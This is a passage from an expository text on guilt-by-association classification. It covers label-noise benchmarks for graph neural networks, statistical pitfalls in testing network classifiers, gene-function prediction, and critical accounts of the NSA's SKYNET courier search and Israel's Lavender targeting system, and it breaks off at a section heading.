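### Graph neural networks with wrong labels

Recent benchmarks test whether graph neural networks are less affected by wrong seeds. In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) corrupted the labels of ten graphs of papers, products, books and web pages in six ways. For each graph, all six methods changed the same share of labels, usually 25 to 36 percent. The figures below show how often GraphSAGE then classified nodes correctly on three of the graphs.

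| How the researchers chose the wrong labels | Cora-ML (papers) | History (books) | Photo (products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 87.0% | 83.2% | 73.3% |
| Any other class at random | 73.6% | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| One fixed wrong class for each true class | 66.5% | 78.8% | 66.1% |
| A class common among the node's neighbours | 80.2% | 81.7% | 73.6% |
| A language model's own mistakes | 70.3% | 66.5% | 59.3% |

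On the book and product graphs, making about a third of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point. The same number of mistakes by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which classified the items from their descriptions, lowered it by 14 to 17 points. The model's errors followed plausible associations, such as placing *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under "Middle East" instead of "World". Random errors partly cancel out, but the network learns a false rule from errors that repeatedly confuse the same kinds of case. An analyst who tends to mistake religious teachers for recruiters would make such repeated errors.

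The row for neighbours' classes is the closest to guilt by association, because a node is given a label from its neighbours. These errors did little damage to overall accuracy on the three graphs, probably because they agreed with the labels around them. That agreement would also make them hard to notice. They were much more harmful on four small web-page graphs where linked pages usually belonged to different classes. On the Cornell graph, for example, accuracy fell from 76.8 to 60.8 percent.

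GraphSAGE performed best overall among the basic designs. With the language model's errors, it averaged 59.7 percent across all ten graphs, compared with 51.6 percent for a standard graph convolutional network, which blends a node's features with its neighbours'. A network that ignored the links averaged 56.3 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute GraphSAGE's result to its separate weights for a node's own features, which limit how much error comes in from its neighbours. This revises one part of the 2005 account, since a modern network need not lose information about the individual.

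The benchmarks do not overturn the older finding about mostly wrong seeds. Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, worked out how random errors blur the labels around a node. With K classes and a share p of labels wrong, the expected difference between the shares of any two classes among a node's neighbours is multiplied by:

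1 − pK / (K − 1)

On Cora, which has seven classes, making half the labels wrong at random leaves 42 percent of the difference between classes. The true class is still by far the most common label because the errors are spread across the six others. A plain graph network trained with these labels classified 79.3 percent of papers correctly. When the researchers mislabeled papers from each class as a single other class, accuracy fell to 63.1 percent with only 40 percent of labels wrong.

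A suspect list has only two classes, so every error puts a person in the other class. The multiplier becomes 1 − 2p, which is 0 when half the labels are wrong and negative when more than half are. When it is negative, the majority label among someone's contacts tends to point to the wrong class, much as the tags did in world 5050. Resilience to random errors on graphs with many classes is therefore weak evidence of resilience on suspect lists.

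An earlier benchmark, *NoisyGL* (2024), also found that label errors did the most harm when they favoured one particular wrong class. General-purpose methods for handling wrong labels did not make graph networks significantly more robust. Errors spread most in graphs with few links, and adding links helped contain them. Extra links can dilute a wrong label among correct ones, but work by Dallachiesa and colleagues suggests that this helps only if the added links are real.

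Finding the wrong labels is another option, but it is difficult even with known errors to train on. Kim and colleagues trained detectors on 80 percent of the nodes in each graph, with the wrong labels marked. On the remaining nodes, the best type of detector, which used the nodes' own features and ignored the links, ranked a wrong label as more suspect than a correct one only about 77 percent of the time on average.

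Kumar and Hemachandra's detector does use links, and flags a label if removing it would make the labels around the node's neighbours more uniform. With 40 percent of Cora's labels wrong at random, one version caught 954 of 1,050 wrong labels but also flagged 599 of 1,658 correct ones. Most of the correct labels it flagged were on nodes whose neighbours belonged to several classes, and the researchers added a further check to reduce these errors. On Idris's street, a detector of this kind could flag a correct record of his innocence because his cousin is on the list. It could also miss an error that affected a whole family, because wrong labels that agree make a neighbourhood more uniform.

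## Why tests of accuracy mislead

In most of those experiments, the researchers knew everyone's true class. An agency usually has one contact graph and an incomplete list of members. It can test a program with a hold-out test, which hides some of the known labels and counts how many the program recovers. Cross-validation repeats this with different labels hidden and averages the results. Both methods are reliable when cases are independent, but on a network a program can score well and still be bad at finding unknown members.

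### Linked people are not independent cases

If a program misjudges Idris because of his cousin, it will probably misjudge Idris's brothers for the same reason. Wang, Neville and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation*, worked out how much such shared mistakes add to the uncertainty of a measured error rate:

variance = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + ρL/n)

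Here p is the error rate, n is the number of people tested, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of linked people. L is the number of links among the people tested, counted once in each direction, so L/n is the average number of tested contacts per person.

Suppose a classifier is tested on 400 people who live in 25 compounds of 16, and everyone phones everyone else in their compound, so each person has 15 contacts. If the correlation ρ between two contacts' errors is 0.2, the variance of the measured error rate is 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 4 times what it would be for 400 unrelated people. The test is therefore only as precise as one on 100 unrelated people. For a measured error rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

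Shared contacts can also distort what a program learns. Jensen and Neville (2002) studied data in which many cases link to the same few objects and cases that share an object tend to have the same class. They found that learning algorithms could strongly favour certain features regardless of how predictive they were. If 200 listed members all use the same three shops, a trait of those shops may seem to be supported by 200 independent cases when there are only three.

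The problem gets worse when comparing two programs. A common method is to split one network at random several times, test both programs on each split and apply a t-test, a standard check of whether a difference could be due to chance. The t-test should wrongly indicate a difference only 5 percent of the time. But Wang and colleagues report that Jennifer Neville, Brian Gallagher, Tina Eliassi-Rad and Tao Wang had found that this error rate could be as high as 50 percent on networks.

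Tests of accuracy can mislead partly because their splits overlap. In a network of 300 people with 30 percent of labels known, each split leaves 210 people to test, and any two splits share about 147 of them. Ten splits are therefore largely the same test repeated, and their results agree more closely than those of ten separate tests would. The overlap is greatest when few labels are known, which is usually the case for an intelligence agency.

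Neville and her co-authors proposed network cross-validation, which uses test sets that do not overlap, such as ten groups of 30. For each group, the known labels come from the other 270 people. The program estimates every hidden label, but the researchers count its mistakes only among the 30.

Network cross-validation greatly reduces false differences between programs, but its small test sets mean it often misses real ones. In simulations where two programs' error rates differed by 4 percentage points, it detected the difference only 20 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues instead kept the large overlapping test sets and corrected the variance, which raised the detection rate to 80 percent without bringing back the false differences. They found a similar pattern on networks of films linked by their producers.

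These corrections make it safer to conclude that one program beats another on a given network. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Classification Models* addresses a related problem, the gap between a cross-validated error rate and the error to expect on new cases. Its method estimates this gap and adds it to the cross-validated rate. None of these methods can correct for an unrepresentative list of members.

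### Known people also serve as evidence

Macskassy and Provost point out that the known labels in a network first help to train the program and then serve as evidence about the labelled people's contacts. An analyst who hides only Idris's label leaves his cousin's label available to the program, so the test measures how well the program classifies someone whose relatives are already labelled. In use, the program also has to classify people in parts of the network where nobody has a label.

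Test results depend heavily on how many labels are hidden. In Macskassy and Provost's experiments, relaxation labelling did much better when most labels were known. A program can also learn from the identity of particular nodes, for example that people who call a certain shop are often members. That would help on the graph it was trained on but not in another city.

Gaps in the graph can make a program look worse than it is. Ahmed, Neville and Kompella (2012), in *Network Sampling Designs for Relational Classification*, ran the relational neighbour formula on samples from two citation networks and a Facebook network of 7,315 users. On the citation networks, the formula ranked papers less well in samples containing 10 to 30 percent of the papers than in the full network, whichever of four sampling methods they used. They also note that a snowball sample misses many links to the nodes at its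 edge.

### Finding members the way investigators found them

A hold-out test can also be circular. In another invented example, Adil, Boris, Carla, Dana and Emil belong to an armed group. The police arrest Adil after a tip-off, find Boris and Carla in his phone records, and then find Dana in Boris's. Emil only ever meets the others in person, so the police never hear of him. An analyst takes a simple rule that flags anyone who has phoned a listed member and tests it by hiding each of the four listed names in turn.

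| Member | Phone contacts on the list | Does the rule flag them? |
|---|---|---|
| Adil | Boris, Carla | Yes |
| Boris | Adil, Dana | Yes |
| Carla | Adil | Yes |
| Dana | Boris | Yes |
| Emil (not listed, so not tested) | None | No |

The rule recovers all four members on the police's list, which it was almost certain to do because the police built the list by following phone calls. It misses the one member they still need to find. If Dana were only a customer of Boris's whom the police had listed by mistake, the score would be the same, because the test would count recovering her name as a success. The test also leaves out all the innocent people who phoned Boris.

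When a test uses very few known cases, such as the seven in the NSA's test of its courier search, its result depends heavily on how investigators found each one.

Biologists have measured a similar effect. In *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) predicted missing links using only the number of links each node already had. This worked very well when they hid 30 percent of a network's links and tried to recover them, but badly when they used networks compiled from published studies to predict the results of systematic experiments on the same kind of biology.

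The published studies had concentrated on certain genes, so the hidden links were concentrated on the same genes as the visible ones. Zietz and colleagues call this inspection bias, and warn that it can produce good cross-validation scores for models that generalise poorly. For a targeting system, the equivalent of their harder test would be to check whether it finds members whom investigators had identified without using anyone's contacts.

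### Counting unknown people as innocent

A tester also needs non-members to measure false alarms, and the easy way to get them is to count everyone who is not on the list as a non-member. Suppose a test covers 10,000 people, including 100 members, of whom only 40 are listed. Program A flags 30 listed members, 30 unlisted members and 40 non-members. Program B, which reproduces the list more closely, flags 36 listed members, 4 unlisted members and 60 non-members.

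| | A, measured | A, true | B, measured | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 60% | 36% | 40% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0.70% | 0.40% | 0.64% | 0.61% |

Program B scores better than Program A on all three measures, although it is actually worse on each. The test counts the unlisted members that A finds as false alarms and the ones that B misses as correct decisions. It understates both programs' precision and overstates their detection rates, so knowing that some members are missing from the list is not enough. The size of the error depends on how much the missing members resemble the listed ones.

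Overall accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, is even less useful here. A program that flagged nobody would have a measured accuracy of 99.6 percent, ahead of A's 99.2 percent. With the true labels, A would still score 99.2 percent, but the program that flagged nobody would fall to 99.0 percent.

### Good rankings with a poor top

Researchers often summarise a ranking by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold or on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing programs. But AUC gives the same weight to the bottom of the list as to the top, where an agency acts.

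An agency might rank 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. One program spreads the members evenly through the first 100,000 places. Its AUC is about 0.95, yet 99 of every 100 people in those places are not members. A second program puts 500 members in the first 500 places and scatters the other 500 at random through the rest. Its AUC is only about 0.75. An agency that can investigate 500 people would find about 5 members with the first program and 500 with the second.

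### Who gets checked, and who records the result

Investigators mostly check the people a program has flagged, so following up real cases can overstate the share of members the program detects, even though it should be better than testing on old labels. Suppose a program flags 100 people, of whom 40 are members, and misses another 60 members. If investigators check only the flagged people, the detection rate calculated from their files will be 100 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent.

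Follow-up checks can still measure precision if they rest on independent evidence. If investigators treat a call to a suspect as confirmation, they will tend to confirm the program's mistakes for the same reason the program made them. Confirming half of the 60 non-members in this example would raise the recorded precision from 40 to 70 percent. The risk is greater when the body that chose the targets also records who they were, because it has an interest in appearing to have chosen correctly. A person killed in a strike cannot dispute the record. The reliability of the sample check that anonymous sources have described for Lavender therefore depends on who judged the cases and what evidence they used.

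Biologists can measure how reliable a check is. In *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping*, Lambourne, Yadav and colleagues (2026) evaluated a laboratory test for whether two yeast proteins bind. It detected 22 percent of 108 pairs known to bind and none of 198 random pairs. A positive result was therefore strong evidence of binding, while a negative result meant little. An agency would similarly need to know how often its investigators clear real members and how often they confirm innocent people as members.

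### Guilt by association among genes

Biologists also use guilt by association to predict what genes do. The nodes are genes, and two genes are linked if, for example, their proteins bind to each other or the genes tend to be active together. If most of a gene's neighbours help repair DNA, the gene may do so too, and biologists can test this prediction with a laboratory experiment.

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, asked how much of the method's success depends on which genes are linked to which. They used a network of 74,932 interactions between human proteins and the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of gene functions. GeneMANIA, a well-known program, predicted gene functions with an average AUC of 0.70. They then ranked the genes by their number of links and used that one list to predict every function. The list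 had an average AUC of 0.63, so its advantage over chance (0.5) was about two-thirds of GeneMANIA's.

The list does well because some genes have many functions, and those genes also tend to have many links. Someone who names these genes as candidates for every function will often be right without knowing anything about a particular function. GeneMANIA already reduces the weight of links to highly connected genes, but the effect remained.

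A higher score could be weaker evidence of real association. For two functions, Gillis and Pavlidis compared the program's results with those from 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of links. Almost no random network did as well as the program on the function with an AUC of 0.67, but about 35 matched it on the function with an AUC of 0.78.

The top of the list was also much less impressive than the AUC. On average, only 3.8 percent of GeneMANIA's first 50 genes were known to have the function, so a laboratory that tested all 50 could expect to confirm only about two known cases. That rate was still 14 times better than chance, and some of the other genes may have the function but not have been identified yet.

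The next year, in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule in Gene Networks*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2012) found that much of the remaining success came from very few links. A network of only 23 links among 45 mouse genes predicted functions as well as a real network of 4.5 million links. They had chosen the 23 links using the known functions, so this result shows only that a few links can be enough for a good score.

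Their yeast experiment is stronger evidence because it used real links. They removed each of 72,481 links, one at a time, and retested the predictions for 1,746 functions. On average, the most important link for a function accounted for 39 percent of the program's performance, or 24 percent when each link's share was capped at 100 percent. Most new predictions would depend on other links, so a good cross-validation score gives little reason to trust them. The main exception was protein complexes, groups of proteins that bind together and are densely linked to one another.

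### Later replies

Singh-Blom and colleagues tested another program and found that almost all its top ten candidate genes for eight diseases were shared by at least two of the diseases. They saw no problem with this. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues (2013) agreed that such predictions could be correct, but argued that a biologist would want to know whether a prediction was specific to the disease.

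Pavlidis and colleagues also discuss CAFA, a contest in which teams predicted the functions of little-studied proteins before the Gene Ontology's curators recorded them. On the organisers' own measure, predicting the most common functions beat many of the entries. They concluded that the contest was partly about predicting what the curators would write down. A program that predicts whom an agency will list next could likewise score well whether or not the agency is right.

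More recent work supports the concern about highly connected genes but not the idea that specific links are worthless. Zietz and colleagues found that the number of links often accounted for most of the performance. *State of the interactomes* (2024) uses a ranking by number of links as its baseline, much as Gillis and Pavlidis had recommended.

*Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow* (2026) tests programs that start from known disease genes and pick out related ones. Rewiring the network while keeping each gene's number of links typically made the programs pick very different genes. This shows that none of the programs relied on the number of links alone, but not that they picked the right genes.

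Lambourne and colleagues combined four systematic maps of yeast proteins, which avoid published research's focus on well-studied proteins. They report that guilt by association on the combined map successfully predicted gene function.

### From genes to people

The gene studies suggest two checks for a contact graph. The first is to compare a program's results with a list of people ranked only by their number of contacts. A clinic's phone number may be close to smugglers, fighters and aid workers alike, so a program could rank it highly in three unrelated searches. The second is to remove individual links and see whether the program's accuracy score falls sharply, as it might if most of the known members had shared one phone. Inspection bias probably affects contact graphs too, because a person under surveillance has more recorded contacts than an equally sociable neighbour who isn't being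 watched.

The size of the effect in genes does not apply to a search for members of an armed group. A gene can have dozens of functions, so one list can be partly right about all of them, but the search has only one class to predict. Ranking people by their number of contacts would work only if members had more contacts than other people, or if investigators were more likely to list well-connected members. In Macskassy and Provost's simulated worlds, malicious people had fewer contacts than others, so such a list would have put them near the bottom. The relational neighbour formula also divides by a person's total contacts, so having many contacts does not automatically produce a high score.

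Unlike genes, people can change their behaviour to avoid detection. A biologist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment, and a mistake about a gene usually wastes some laboratory time. But a wrong prediction about a person can lead to arrest or death before anyone has tested it.

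## SKYNET: an internal evaluation of courier detection

The NSA's courier search is a rare case in which the builders' own test of such a program is public. The test appears in slides dated June 5, 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The slides describe part of SKYNET, a program that looked for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Those leaders distrusted phones and sent messages by hand, so a courier could lead investigators to them, as one led the CIA to Osama bin Laden.

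### Resemblance without call chaining

The analysts started with seven known courier selectors, each a phone number paired with the identity code of a SIM card. They described each selector by 80 features calculated from phone records. The couriers travelled more than most people, for example, so their phones connected to more cell towers. The analysts then scored about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, and a selector scored highly if its features resembled the couriers'. According to the slides The Intercept published, the search worked "without using any call chaining techniques from known selectors". Suspicion therefore came from resemblance, as in the case of Lena, the van driver, and not from contact.

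Some accounts blur the difference between suspicion based on a phone's contacts and suspicion based on its own habits. Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup objected in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Ars Technica, February 2016) that a random sample of Pakistanis breaks up the social graph, while the known couriers stay closely connected. That would be a serious flaw in the test of a relational classifier, but it matters much less for a program that compares each phone's own habits. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) listed "social media activity" among the features, though the slides do not mention it.

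Contacts may still have played some part. According to The Intercept, the slides list "social network" among the things the analysts measured, so some of the 80 features may count how many people a phone calls. The wider SKYNET program did use contacts. The companion slides from The Intercept list courier models among many other items, including common contacts and people who travel together. Their advice to analysts is to find phones that meet at the same place, check them for common contacts, and "repeat procedure with resulting selectors". A phone selected for its travel could then become the starting point for a search through its contacts.

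### A test with seven known couriers

The analysts used a leave-one-out test, a form of cross-validation:

1. They hid one of the seven courier selectors.
2. They trained the program on the other six.
3. They scored the hidden selector and compared it with randomly chosen Pakistani selectors, which they assumed were not couriers.
4. They repeated this for each of the seven.

The evaluation tested two methods. The simpler one averaged the known couriers' features and ranked every phone by its closeness to that average. The other was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. Some versions used only the features labeled "outgoing" in the slides.

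| Training examples | Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random order | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 |
| Known couriers | Closeness to average, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 | – |
| Known couriers | Closeness to average, outgoing features | 43% | 1/27,000 | – |
| Known couriers | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
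| Known couriers and phones from reports | Random forest, outgoing features | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

At a 50 percent miss rate, the threshold is high enough that the classifier misses half the couriers. The random forest did far better than the simpler method, whose 20 percent false alarm rate would have produced 11 million false alarms across Pakistan.

The false alarm rate also depended on the comparison group. In early experiments with the simpler method, the miss rate and the false alarm rate were equal, at somewhere between 10 and 20 percent. Performance became "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners.

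Seven cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Half of seven is three and a half, so the program must have found three or four couriers at any actual threshold. If it found four, the detection rate for couriers in general could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. Even that range assumes the seven were a random sample of couriers, but they were the ones the NSA knew about.

The seven known selectors may belong to fewer than seven people. A courier who changed SIMs could account for two of them, and holding one out for testing would leave his other SIM in the training data. The slides do not show who used which selector. They label the known selectors as either "Remote Comms" or "Local Comms", which suggests at least two patterns of use and leaves even fewer examples of each.

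Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the assessment was "completely bullshit" if the analysts had trained and tested the program on the same records. The analysts avoided this with the couriers by withholding each one from training before scoring it, so Nextgov was wrong to report that the program had apparently not been tested on new data. But the slides do not make clear whether the random forest was tested on the same 100,000 random selectors it was trained on. If it was, it may have partly memorised those phones as harmless, and the real false alarm rate would then be higher than 0.18 percent.

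Ball's other objections hold either way. There were too few known couriers to train or test on, and a program trained on them would overlook any courier who behaved differently. He was milder in his comments to SC Magazine, where he called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

### False alarms among 55 million phones

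A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent across 55 million selectors means about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 percent means about 4,400. Grothoff and Porup gave a figure of 15,000 for the lower rate because they applied it to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones the NSA had scanned. A reply in the Guardian, which cur.at reproduces, contains the same mistake.

The program's precision depends on how many couriers there were, and the slides give no estimate of this. The figures below assume that the program found half of them.

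| Courier selectors among the 55 million | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even at the lower rate, there would have to be about 8,800 courier selectors in total for half of the flagged selectors to belong to couriers. That seems a very large number to serve the senior leaders of an organisation in hiding.

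The lower rate is uncertain because 0.008 percent of 100,000 test selectors is only eight phones. With so small a count, the expected number of false alarms in the full population could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. Counting unknown couriers as innocent could also inflate the rate slightly. If the country had 1,000 courier selectors, a random sample of 100,000 would include about two of them.

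George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, pointed out to Grothoff and Porup that precision would be much higher if the NSA applied the program only to people within two hops of known suspects. Suppose 100,000 phones within two hops included 100 couriers. At the 0.18 percent false positive rate, the program would flag 50 couriers and about 180 other people, for a precision of 22 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because people connected to suspects may travel to the same towns for the same family occasions.

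The figure of 99,000 is hypothetical. It is the number of people who would score above a threshold chosen to report a test result, and the slides do not show that the NSA ever flagged everyone above it. When the analysts ran the program on the full population, they reported on the 100 and 500 highest-scoring selectors.

### Training examples from intelligence reports

Adding training examples produced the fall from 0.18 to 0.008 percent. The analysts searched Anchory, a collection of intelligence reports, for reports containing both the code "S2I11" and the word "courier". They took the mobile numbers from these reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

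A phone number in a report about couriers might belong to a courier's brother, or to someone an analyst had considered and ruled out. Some numbers may have been in the reports because a suspect had called them, which would bring suspicion by contact into a search that did no call chaining itself. The target also widened from phones resembling those of known couriers to phones resembling those of well-travelled people in reports about couriers. In the terms used earlier, the seeds changed and the specification drifted, although the slides still describe the target as couriers.

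The filter for interesting travel makes the process partly circular. The analysts believed that couriers travel in distinctive ways, so they chose examples of people who did, and a program trained on those examples will favour distinctive travel. If they also tested the program on the added examples, it would have scored well for recovering the analysts' own selection rule.

The slides do not show whether they did. They do not give the number of added examples or say whether the hidden cases were still only the original seven. Testing on the seven alone would have been fairer, but even then the reports might have included other phones used by the same couriers, or by people who travelled with them. A hidden courier would then have had a near-copy in the training data.

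However, the added examples worsened the mean reciprocal rank, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, so second place counts as 1/2 and two-hundredth place as 1/200. It depends mostly on the couriers nearest the top, while the false alarm rate at a 50 percent miss rate depends on the middle-ranked courier. With so few couriers, a change in the position of one or two could move either figure. The analysts' closing slide combines the 0.008 percent false alarm rate from the program's second version with the mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10 from its first.

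### Overlap with existing surveillance

The analysts' main evidence from the full population was that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had chosen them for surveillance. A slide says this led them to believe they were "on the right track". A random 500 would have included 0.64 tasked selectors on average, so the program found 33 times as many as expected by chance. Among the top 100 it found 6, or 46 times the number expected.

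That difference is too large to be luck, but it has several possible explanations. The seven couriers were probably already under surveillance, and so were many of the phones in the intelligence reports. A random forest also tends to give its own training examples high scores. Unless the analysts removed those examples before counting, some of the 21 could be phones used to train the model, and the rise from 5 to 21 could partly reflect the larger number of examples. It is unclear from the slides whether the analysts removed them.

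Being under surveillance is also a poor proxy for being a courier. The random baseline of 0.64 in 500 implies that the NSA was monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million selectors, for all sorts of reasons. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list of hits included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". If analysts had originally chosen some of these people for their travel, the program matched those choices by using the same trait.

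The other 479 selectors had no such history. The next slide presents untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns as discoveries. Phones already under surveillance therefore counted as confirmation of the method and other phones as new leads, so neither result could count against it. Following up a random sample of the 479 would have tested the method, but the slides report no such follow-up. The analysts were fairly cautious, calling the results preliminary and writing that the number of tasked selectors was "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use.

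### The case of Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It gives his watch-list number and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Grothoff and Porup called him the highest-rated target overall, but the slide does not support that.

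Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden more than once and received several of his recorded messages for broadcast. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" was not a member of either group. In a written statement, he called it an absurd distortion to infer a journalist's affiliation from a contact book, call logs or sources. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he said he had published every interview and that US officials could have asked him about his work at any time. He also feared for his safety: "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you."

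The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain the label. Files from bin Laden's compound partly support Zaidan's account, since al-Qaeda members wrote about him as a journalist they felt comfortable dealing with. In 2010 bin Laden discussed how to influence a documentary Zaidan was planning without appearing to be involved. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had interviewed bin Laden, said that by the same standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

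Zaidan's watch-list number suggests that the government had a file on him before the program scored him, and the slide presented that file as evidence that the program worked. But his work as a reporter may explain both the file and the high score. Intelligence agencies will open a file on a reporter who meets militants, and the travel required for those meetings will give him a high score.

According to the Guardian reply, Zaidan was a success on the program's own terms, because the aim was to find people closely linked to al-Qaeda who might carry useful information, and he had carried messages from its leaders. This is a reasonable defence of the program as a way of finding leads, but it does not justify the label "member of al-Qa'ida". The target in the slides is a role, courier for al-Qaeda's leaders, but the features measure patterns of movement and phone use that a reporter can share.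 Whether Zaidan was a hit or a false alarm depends on whether the score is taken to represent the role or the behaviour.

Al Jazeera later moved him from Islamabad to its headquarters, according to Courthouse News. He has since left journalism for politics. Jordan Daily reports that Syria's transitional president appointed him media adviser in August 2025. It also calls him a former Muslim Brotherhood figure, without giving evidence. Neither the appointment nor that description is relevant to whether he belonged to al-Qaeda in 2012.

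### Claims about drone strikes

Grothoff and Porup suggested that SKYNET's errors might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, and wrote of a "final kill list". They based this on the program's error rates and estimates that drone strikes in Pakistan had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* repeated the suggestion. But the slides do not connect any selector to a strike, and Grothoff and Porup concede that no outsider knows what happened after the program labelled someone.

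The Guardian reply found "zero evidence" that the output had fed a kill list. It pointed out that the slides describe an experiment, that the courier models were one tool among many, and that killing a courier would destroy the lead to his superiors. In the companion slides, a person also reviews the travel reports and decides which to pursue. It is therefore unlikely that a score alone was enough to order a strike, but a score could still have helped to put someone under surveillance that later ended in a strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reports that other leaked documents describe using phone tracking to find drone targets. Neither source mentions the courier scores.

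In 2017 Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government, claiming it had put them on a list of people it might kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let Zaidan cite the leaked material but dismissed his claim. He had not alleged that a strike had targeted even one person on the SKYNET list, and the court considered his inference from that list to a kill list "mere speculation". The judge ruled on Zaidan's allegations before either side had produced evidence, so the decision does not establish that the two lists were unconnected.

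The court at first let Kareem's claim proceed because he described five near misses in Syria, at least one involving a type of missile the US uses. According to *US Invokes State Secrets to Block Lawsuit Challenging Kill List*, a judge later dismissed his case too, after the government invoked its privilege to keep state secrets out of court.

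## Lavender: testimony, technical clues and the official account

Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to intelligence officers who used it, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Nobody has published an internal evaluation of it like the NSA's slides on its courier search. Public knowledge comes from anonymous testimony, from a lecture and a book by Israeli officers, and from the military's own statements. These sources conflict on whether Lavender scores people at all.

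### What the officers described

The testimony first appeared in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham, produced with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill. All six had served in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on October 7, 2023.

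They described a program that learned the characteristics of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), another armed group, and looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, or 1.6 percent of the population, most of them as junior militants.

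About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to act on Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The officers said that the only remaining check for junior targets was whether the person was a man, because the armed wings had no women in their ranks. This could catch a woman flagged by mistake, but it could not show whether a man had been wrongly flagged. An officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds on the check and said that it doesn't take long to recognise a male voice. At that rate, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. After the check, the army considered how many civilians the strike might kill.

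Some of these claims have more witnesses than others.

| Claim | Officers cited for it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each person | B. |
| Officers used a lower threshold on days without enough targets | B. |
| The meaning of "Hamas operative" was sometimes broader | B. |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One who worked with the data science team |
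| Strikes hit men who had been given a militant's phone | B. |

The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six interviews, which Abraham shared before publication. It attributes two of B.'s remarks to different officers, so a reader comparing the articles could mistake one witness for two.

The officers also disagree about how long the mass strikes on junior militants lasted. One, E., said they took place only in the first week or two and that the army then stopped them to save bombs. Another said the army began tracking everyone marked by Lavender a few weeks into the war, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. If E. is right, these strikes were ending about when officers got permission to rely on Lavender.

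The account is more credible because officers who defended the system described it in much the same way as its critics did. B. had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another officer thought that investigating every junior militant would take too long in a war, and accepted that some strikes would hit the wrong people.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 in *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years and had already published some of the accounts in news reports. The film adds witnesses but is not independent of the 2024 report. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers described an AI-assisted system that identified targets using data from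 thousands of hacked phones. If that system was Lavender, it may have had access to much more than call records.

### Clues from a lecture and a book

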